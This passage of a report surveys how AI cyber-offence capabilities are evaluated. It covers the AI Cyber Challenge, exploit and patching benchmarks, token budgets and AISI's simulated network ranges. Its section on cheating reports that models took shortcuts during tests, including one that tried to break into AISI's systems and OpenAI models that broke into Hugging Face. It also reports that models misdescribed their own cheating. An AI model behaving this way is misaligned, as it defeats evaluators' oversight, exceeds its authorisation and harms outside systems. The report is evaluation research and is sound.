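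For patching, they used two agents and gave each a working proof and a crash report for every flaw. MultiRetrieval, one of the simpler agents in Atlantis, searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. It correctly fixed 31 flaws, while Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data predates the contest, so neither could have memorised the flaws.

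These results make several of the finalists look weak, because four of the seven systems found fewer flaws in the final than plain fuzzing found in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues count 28 flaws each for Trail of Bits, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish, one for Lacrosse, and 34 for Theori, the same number as plain fuzzing.

Yet most of the finalists found flaws that the laboratory fuzzer had missed. Six systems each found between seven and 16 of them, 22 different flaws in all. Language models were probably the main reason, because few teams had improved the fuzzers in other ways. The models were most useful in delta scans, which accounted for 15 of the 22, because the code change indicated where to look. They could also work out complicated file formats from the source code and produce inputs that would still trigger a flaw after the program had decoded or decompressed them.

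The finalists lost ground on the easy flaws, usually through small mismatches between their systems and real software:

- One flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but several systems ran it once and discarded a valid proof.
- One flaw was visible only with a particular bug oracle. Several teams had included that oracle, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
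- Five flaws in one function differed only by line number, and some systems discarded them as duplicates.
- Two projects came with their own fuzzing tools, which broke the systems' standard set-up.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied the three laboratory techniques would have finished in the top three. This is plausible, but much depends on whether a system could have applied them reliably. The laboratory fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, whereas the finalists had to divide their computers among 301 harnesses. The patching agents received proofs even for flaws that fuzzing could not find. Nobody built the combined system and ran it unattended for six days, the task at which the finalists had failed.

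Zhang and colleagues think the final's challenges rewarded wide coverage of real software more than the ability to solve exceptionally difficult problems. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examines the flaws that the organisers planted in curl. Three were nearly the same mistake, each in the code for a made-up protocol. The maintainer found them all "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools would catch them, but hadn't looked closely at the other projects.

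The post suggests that reinserting old flaws from curl's history would have been more realistic. But a language model may have read about those flaws in training. The organisers avoided this by writing most of the flaws by hand, using past ones as inspiration.

### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

The laboratory tests checked patches unusually carefully. Software first confirmed that each patched program could be built, no longer crashed when given the proof, and passed the project's tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed all three checks.

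| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Rejected by the experts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

MultiRetrieval's patches passed the automatic checks for 57 of the 63 flaws (90%), but it correctly fixed only 49%. The checks also ranked MultiRetrieval above Claude Code, although Claude Code produced more correct patches. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later benchmark in which checking only the crashing input also inflated the success rate, by a factor of 1.83 on average.

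Some of the rejected patches removed only the symptom, such as by limiting how many times a loop could run instead of fixing the mistake that made it endless. Others blocked only the route by which the proof had reached the flaw. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that no test covered. Another stopped a crash by removing a line that released memory, which made the program slowly use up the computer's memory.

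Finding these mistakes took much more effort than making them. Generating Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model use, and the experts spent one person-week checking them.

The best finalists had lower rates of incorrect patches, which Zhang and colleagues put at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes or asked a model to criticise the patch. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, had no incorrect patches, though it submitted only 11.

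The two ranges aren't strictly comparable. The 38% to 46% comes from expert review of patches for all 63 flaws. The 16% to 21% comes from the contest's accuracy figures, and the finalists could leave out flaws they hadn't found or couldn't fix. The contest also counted some other failures as inaccurate, such as patches that stopped the program from building. So part of the finalists' advantage may come from attempting easier cases, and part of their error rate may come from failures other than subtle mistakes. Even so, extra checks clearly help but don't catch everything.

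Two simple agents used a model from early 2025 to write patches, and 38% to 46% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Georgia Tech (2026), the home university of many of the researchers, summarises this too broadly as a result about "AI-generated patches".

Newer models do better on the same flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding agent and model in February 2026 and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. Each combination had only one run, so small differences between them mean little. The earlier figure pools three runs, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

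Even for the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. That is roughly half the earlier 38% for Claude Code, but a maintainer still can't tell from the checks which patches are wrong. Among 145 wrong patches that the researchers sorted by type, the most common faults were changing the program's normal behaviour (55 cases) and treating the symptom rather than the cause (38 cases). Reviewers disagreed about four patches, so "correct" is partly a matter of judgement.

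When another model chose among patches from several agents, its choices were usually somewhat better than any single agent's patches. Three candidates generally worked as well as ten.

### What people still supplied

No person could intervene during the final, but people had already done much of the work in the first two stages. The organisers chose the targets and supplied a standard way to build each program, the harnesses and, in some cases, a way to run the program's tests. Five teams had also collected starting inputs from public sources. The systems were therefore autonomous in finding, proving and patching flaws, and in checking their own patches. They also did some triage, since they had to recognise duplicates and judge the organisers' reports.

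Triage counted for little in the scores, since judging all 13 reports correctly would have earned at most 13 points. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits confirmed a report only if they had a matching proof, and never declared one false. This was a sensible way to protect their scores, but identifying false reports is a large part of a maintainer's work. The 42-b3yond-6ug team's system judged all 13 reports and got ten right.

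Five further challenges, including one from OpenSSL, came without harnesses, so systems had to work out which parts of the program an attacker could reach. The organisers did not score them. Zhang and colleagues propose that future contests test "full autonomy", including writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* includes SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses, along with the seven finalist systems.

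The 2025 final also left out deployment, which the machines of 2016 had handled themselves. The organisers collected the patches and judged them later. The second contest used far more realistic software than the first but covered fewer stages. Afterwards, people confirmed the real flaws and reported them to maintainers.

### Testing parts and testing whole systems

The final offers a rare comparison between tests of separate skills and an end-to-end test on the same flaws. In several cases, a component did worse inside a working system than by itself. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching system, reports that the system fixed 84 of 92 flaws (91%) in the team's own tests and 31 of 43 (72%) in the final. Some of that drop may be because the flaws in the final were harder.

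One Wireshark flaw allows a cleaner comparison. MultiRetrieval fixed it in the laboratory, but Atlantis, which included the same agent, failed to fix it in the final. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw so that it could handle dozens at once, and building Wireshark took most of that time. In total, the finalists failed to patch nine flaws that at least one laboratory agent had fixed. The finalists had comparable agents, so Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to missing proofs, crowded task schedules and crashes.

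A test of one component can also underestimate what a whole system can do. The finalists patched 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could fix, and they found 22 that the fuzzer missed. A component score is therefore a poor forecast, since the rest of the system can either hinder the component or make up for its failures. But an evaluator who assumes that every other stage will go smoothly will reliably overestimate how much work the system will complete unattended.

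End-to-end scores have the opposite weakness, because they can hide how well each stage worked. 42-b3yond-6ug's system looked mediocre by its total of 105 points, but its 70.1 points for proofs were the second-highest in the contest. The fault was in the code that submitted patches. Separate scores for each stage show roughly where such a system failed, but Zhang and colleagues needed the team's own account to learn why. Often no explanation was available. Even the winners could not tell which part of Atlantis had produced one of its successful proofs, because some of the logs were cut short.

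A controlled test of one component can identify the cause of a failure. After the semifinal, Team Atlanta investigated an Nginx flaw that its agent kept failing to patch. Only five of 20 attempts produced a patch that compiled. When the researchers gave the agent two definitions it had not seen, the number rose to 18. The model was the same in both tests, so the problem was a lack of information.

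No comparable experiment exists for the seven complete systems. Zhang and colleagues did not remove techniques one at a time to measure what each contributed, because the systems are large, very different from one another and expensive to run. The contest can therefore show that a successful system's design worked, but not which parts of it mattered. Zhang and colleagues list the missing experiment among their limitations, and also warn that they may have misread some of the code and that longer fuzzing or another fuzzer could have solved more flaws in the laboratory.

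They recommend that future contests keep logs designed for diagnosing failures, including each system's intermediate results and the state of its machines. They also suggest that the organisers enter their own baseline systems. A plain fuzzer with a simple patching agent, under the same deadlines as the other entrants, would have directly tested the claim about the top three.

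## Tests of single skills in language models

The laboratory tests that followed the AI Cyber Challenge were component evaluations, as are most published tests of language models. Component evaluations are easy to repeat, and AI companies and governments rely on them to track models' progress and judge how dangerous a new model is.

### How evaluators build and score the tests

In capture the flag, the simplest format, a model has to retrieve a hidden string, for example by working out what a compiled program does or breaking weak encryption. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's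 Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's own capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

These tasks are puzzles designed to have a solution. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real software, using 1,507 old flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. The model receives the unfixed code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one, which is good evidence that it triggered the right flaw. Evaluators can also vary how much help they give. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% with only the code.

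In 759 cases, a model's input crashed the fixed version too, so the benchmark gave it no credit. Some of these inputs were among the models' most useful findings. Wang and colleagues traced some of the crashes to 18 incomplete fixes and others to nine zero-days that were still in the newest versions and had gone unnoticed for at least 969 days on average.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model has to build an exploit that runs code without permission. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code (185). A working exploit gives the model access to a hidden flag. A second model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Human experts checked 58 of these judgements. One judge model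 agreed with the experts every time, and another agreed 56 times.

With a two-hour limit and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, including 157 through the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 120 through the assigned flaw. The models captured the rest through other flaws, often nearby ones that were easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues regard these captures as a sign of capability but leave them out of the score so that every model faces the same problem. When they reran the successful tasks with standard defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The highest achievable score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

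Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has a set of 22 short tasks, called Atomic Challenges, that cover network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evading detection. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newer model averaged 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average for evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

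Because scores were already close to the maximum, Irregular built a harder test, *FrontierCyber*. Its challenges use real phones, databases, browsers and other systems, with their normal defences kept on where possible. The model gets a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file, and no hint about where to look. The systems contain no planted flaws, so most challenges require the model to find a flaw and exploit it, which makes FrontierCyber more than a test of one skill. Irregular still chooses each target, sets it up and defines the objective.

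GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular has to predict the difficulty because nobody knows a solution in advance. It considers, for example, how closely researchers have already examined the code and how strong the defences are. Below the Elite level, these predictions don't seem very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The total scores are probably more informative than the scores at each level, and Irregular advises reading results across the whole set. The target systems also change as their makers update them, so models can only be compared fairly on the same snapshot of the benchmark, as these two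 were.

### Old flaws and different settings

The highest score in the 2025 *CyberGym* paper by Wang and colleagues was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. By June 2026 a security version of GPT-5.5 had reached 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Wang and colleagues also checked whether models remembered flaws from their training by comparing results for flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no significant difference.

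OpenAI was less sure about ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Worried about contamination, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's memory of the older flaws could explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and 20 is a small sample.

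The same model can also get different scores from different testers. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of ExploitGym in the benchmark paper in May 2026, but Machine Heart gives 25.95% for June. The tests probably used different limits, instructions or counting rules. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's later 42.4% with the May figure would therefore exaggerate the improvement over GPT-5.5.

### Time horizons

AISI converts its capture-the-flag results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete reliably. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It then fits a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect the model to succeed 80% of the time on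 similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

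Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that AISI could not measure their horizons precisely. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates across the whole set are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, which depends on where a model begins to fail.

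A newer estimate, from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, puts the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 2-hour figure looks low for models that can solve eight-hour tasks every time. They probably fail on some shorter tasks, since human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. The 14-hour figure is longer than the 12-hour task, so it is partly an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

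Progress also appears faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling time was about 38% shorter. A doubling time therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives the budget.

### Scores rise with the token budget

AISI and Irregular had already tested the effect of larger token budgets on models released up to November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

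AISI's later work suggests that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. As models improve and can make use of more tokens, a test with a fixed cap will underestimate them by more.

Time limits have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 produced almost all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept finding more well after two hours. The shorter test had measured Opus 4.6 fairly but understated the gap between the two models.

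A dollar limit also penalises models that cost more per token. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding, proving and patching old flaws in a single run. Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% of the tasks with a limit of $10 per task and 62.6% with no limit.

A single attempt is affordable even with a larger budget. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never reached $60. Evaluations become expensive when they repeat many tasks many times. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $20 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. Cost per success is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

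An evaluator can use the budget with the lowest cost per success to estimate what an attacker would pay, but the hardest tasks a model can solve may need a larger budget. AISI recommends reporting the success rate at a range of budgets and checking whether it has levelled off. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Every model AISI tested tried to cheat

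While a small budget can make a model look weaker than it is, cheating can make it look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A model does not have to intend to deceive anyone. AISI had another language model read the records of its cyber tests and flag such attempts. All five models that it tested had cheated in some runs, and nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

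| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

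These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't mean that AISI's published scores are 8% to 14% too high. The monitor may also have missed some attempts. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected one, though it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed. Cheating did significantly affect an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI cites, by the research non-profit METR.

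Asking the models whether they cheated is unreliable. Their answers described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

Models taking a test can also attack systems outside it. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking ExploitGym in July 2026. OpenAI later built a test for this behaviour from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

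That large improvement on one test may not carry over to others. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### From separate stages to a whole task

A model's scores on single stages don't determine how often it would complete all of them. If a model completes each of five stages 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it has a 59% chance of completing all five. If the same runs would fail at every stage, perhaps because the target is too difficult, the chance is 90%. If no run would fail at more than one stage, a different 10% of runs fails at each stage and the chance is 50%.

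Retries can greatly raise the chance of completing all five stages. If the model can check each stage perfectly and retry once, it fails a stage only when both attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, this happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the model completes all five stages 0.99^5 ≈ 95% of the time.

The 95% depends on the check. If the check catches only a share d of the failures, the model carries on with bad work in the rest. The chance of getting a stage right becomes

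0.9 + (0.1 × d × 0.9)

With d = 0.5, the success rate is 94.5% per stage and 75% for all five. With d = 0, the retries have no effect and the total is back to 59%. A check that also rejects good work lowers the success rate further, because the second attempt may be worse than the first.

Some stages are much easier to check than others. A model can check whether it has opened a protected file, but a patch is harder to judge. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, many wrong patches passed every automatic check.

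A second attempt may also repeat the first mistake. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues found that tasks that failed once overwhelmingly failed again when the model simply retried. They then gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what went wrong. Its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, so the second attempt succeeded on about 11% of the failed tasks. If retries fixed only 11% of failures at each of the five stages, even a check that caught every failure would raise the overall success rate only from 59% to 63%.

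The same benchmark lets us compare a component evaluation with an end-to-end one. The patch-only version gives the model a flaw's proof and crash report, while the end-to-end version gives it only the code and a way to build it. The table also shows what the end-to-end rate would be if finding and patching were independent.

| Model | Patches a given flaw | Finds and proves a flaw | Expected for the whole task | Actual for the whole task |
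|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 33.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 65.9% |

All four models had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Opus 4.5 was tested on an earlier version of the benchmark with 615 flaws, and the other three were tested on a version with 920.

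On the whole task, GPT-5.4 did more than three times as well as Opus 4.5, but the patch-only scores are all between 82% and 88% and make the models look about equally good. Most of the gap came from finding and proving flaws, so a test of that skill would have predicted the end-to-end results much better. A component evaluation can therefore predict end-to-end performance well if it covers the stage that limits the model.

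The three newer models did better than independence predicts, likely in part because models tend to find flaws they understand well enough to fix. The flaws they find also often differ from those in the patching test. GPT-5.4's patches stopped the benchmark's known flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. Some successes are doubtful, since Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches hid the crash without fixing its cause.

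### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

A model can't complete a task more often than it completes the hardest stage the task requires. Failing a necessary stage is therefore evidence that the model can't carry out the attack, while passing one stage is much weaker evidence that it can. Two proposals use this asymmetry in different ways.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities, evaluators examine the whole attack to find its bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise. They then test whether a model reduces what those stages require. The tests cover separate components, but choosing them for their place in an attack avoids the mistake of testing only patching in CyberGym-E2E. However, once a model removes one bottleneck, another stage becomes the bottleneck, and separate tests do not show whether the model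 can get from one stage to the next unaided.

In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer works out what an attacker would need the system to do, chooses simpler proxy tasks that test components of it, and shows that the system fails them. The argument works only if the proxies are easier than the attack, the attacker has no way around them, and the test brings out the model's full ability. A low token cap makes the last condition less likely to hold. A more basic problem is that the leading models now pass many of the tasks a developer would want them to fail. Passing doesn't prove that a model can carry out an attack, but it means the developer can't use this argument to show that the model is incapable of one.

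OpenAI's safety policy sets thresholds that trigger precautions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before releasing it. For a model with Critical capability, it needs safeguards during development as well. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
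- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The first condition covers several stages of an attack but not a complete one, while the second covers an attack from start to finish. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and the evidence it gives in *Path to Astra* mostly concerns the first condition. That evidence includes the ExploitBench results and tests by experts on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do. They can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it is safely below one.

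Irregular's results suggest a more limited capability. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, and Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies' findings may be compatible. OpenAI's experts led its assessments, while the models in Irregular's tests worked toward fixed objectives, and the companies may mean different things by "hardened". Still, the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published account describes only a few.

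Other policies define the danger by its effects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for newcomers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* set its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Neither definition specifies a component or an end-to-end test, so evaluators have to explain how the results of whichever they use bear on that harm. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal cyber threshold and treated cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating.

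OpenAI's thresholds may also change. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

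## Tests of whole attacks in simulated networks

A model that can carry out each stage of an attack separately may still fail at the whole attack. Evaluators test whole attacks in cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can try to take over without harming anyone. In most of the ranges AISI has described, experts arrange vulnerabilities into a chain, so the model has to exploit each one to reach the next.

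### How evaluators count partial progress

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model's goal is to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes both ordinary office systems and operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

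If AISI recorded only whether a model reached the end, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps a model completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from AISI's 2026 paper on its ranges, describes a coarser count that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

Neither count measures the share of the work done, because some steps are much harder than others. An average of 16 steps can mean that a model stopped halfway every time, or that it finished half its runs and failed the rest at the start, so the average is most useful alongside the number of completed runs.

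Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in AISI's time-horizon tests. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models were still making progress at the token limit, so the results are lower bounds.

### The first completed attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished three of ten runs. The model did not complete "Cooling Tower". It got stuck among the office systems, so the result doesn't show whether it could have attacked the industrial ones.

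OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) initially reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps, out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | – |
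| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three completions in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The difference between three and six completions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, but these results don't establish that it is twice as good.

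### Why small gains look like sudden jumps

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that a run ends at the first step the model can't get past. If the model gets past each step with probability p, it completes the range with probability p^32. A 30% completion rate then implies

p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

and a 60% rate implies

p = 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

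Raising the reliability of each step by about two percentage points therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of reliability, along with the average number of steps a model would complete.

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
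| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 31 |

A model whose success rate per step improves from 80% to 90% has halved its failure rate, but an evaluator running ten attempts would probably see no completed attacks before or after. The completion rate then rises rapidly with the next few percentage points of improvement per step. Someone who tracks only completed attacks could easily conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

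The actual runs don't fit these assumptions very well. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and three of its ten runs reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally hard, those seven would have averaged about 12. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so it would have completed about 22% of its runs under the same assumption, but it completed none. Small samples could explain some of this, but it is more likely that a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest and stop most runs.

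If one hard step stops nearly every run, a model that learns to get past it may go from no completions to many. That jump in the completion rate reflects a real change in a specific ability, but small gains across many steps can produce the same jump. An evaluator needs to know where each run stopped to distinguish these cases. The 96.3% figure illustrates how failures compound, but it doesn't measure Mythos Preview's reliability at any particular task.

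### What the first two ranges left out

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The qualifications are important, because the two ranges left out much of what makes a real attack difficult:

- The model started inside the network, so it didn't have to gain first access.
- Nobody was defending the network, and it had no defensive software.
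- The model lost nothing for actions that would have set off security alerts.

Alert penalties could greatly reduce the completion rate of a long attack. Suppose a model never fails at any of the 32 steps, but defenders have a 2% chance of noticing and stopping it at each one. It would complete 0.98^32, or about 52%, of its attacks. The 2% is only an illustration, since real defenders may notice an attack and respond too late. But the calculation shows why a perfect score on an undefended range is weak evidence of how a model would do on a defended one.

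The available evidence suggests that avoiding detection is a relative weakness. In Irregular's skill tests, GPT-6 Astra did much worse on evasion than on attacking networks or exploiting flaws. A range that doesn't penalize triggering alerts would not reveal that weakness.

### A harder range with some defences

AISI responded to the April results by building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Zero Energy has stronger access controls than the earlier ranges and automated software that protects individual computers. AISI gave the model an objective but didn't plant a route to it, so the model had to work out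 its own.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

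An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, presumably refers to the fastest run, since the median run took three times as long.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is too large to be chance, unlike the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, at the same 95% level of confidence. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The success rate already can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still can, since GPT-6.2 Astra took 36% of its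 predecessor's time and cost 39% as much.

This is much stronger evidence about real networks than the earlier completions. There was no chain of planted weaknesses to follow, so the models had to form hypotheses about the protected systems, test them and build tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

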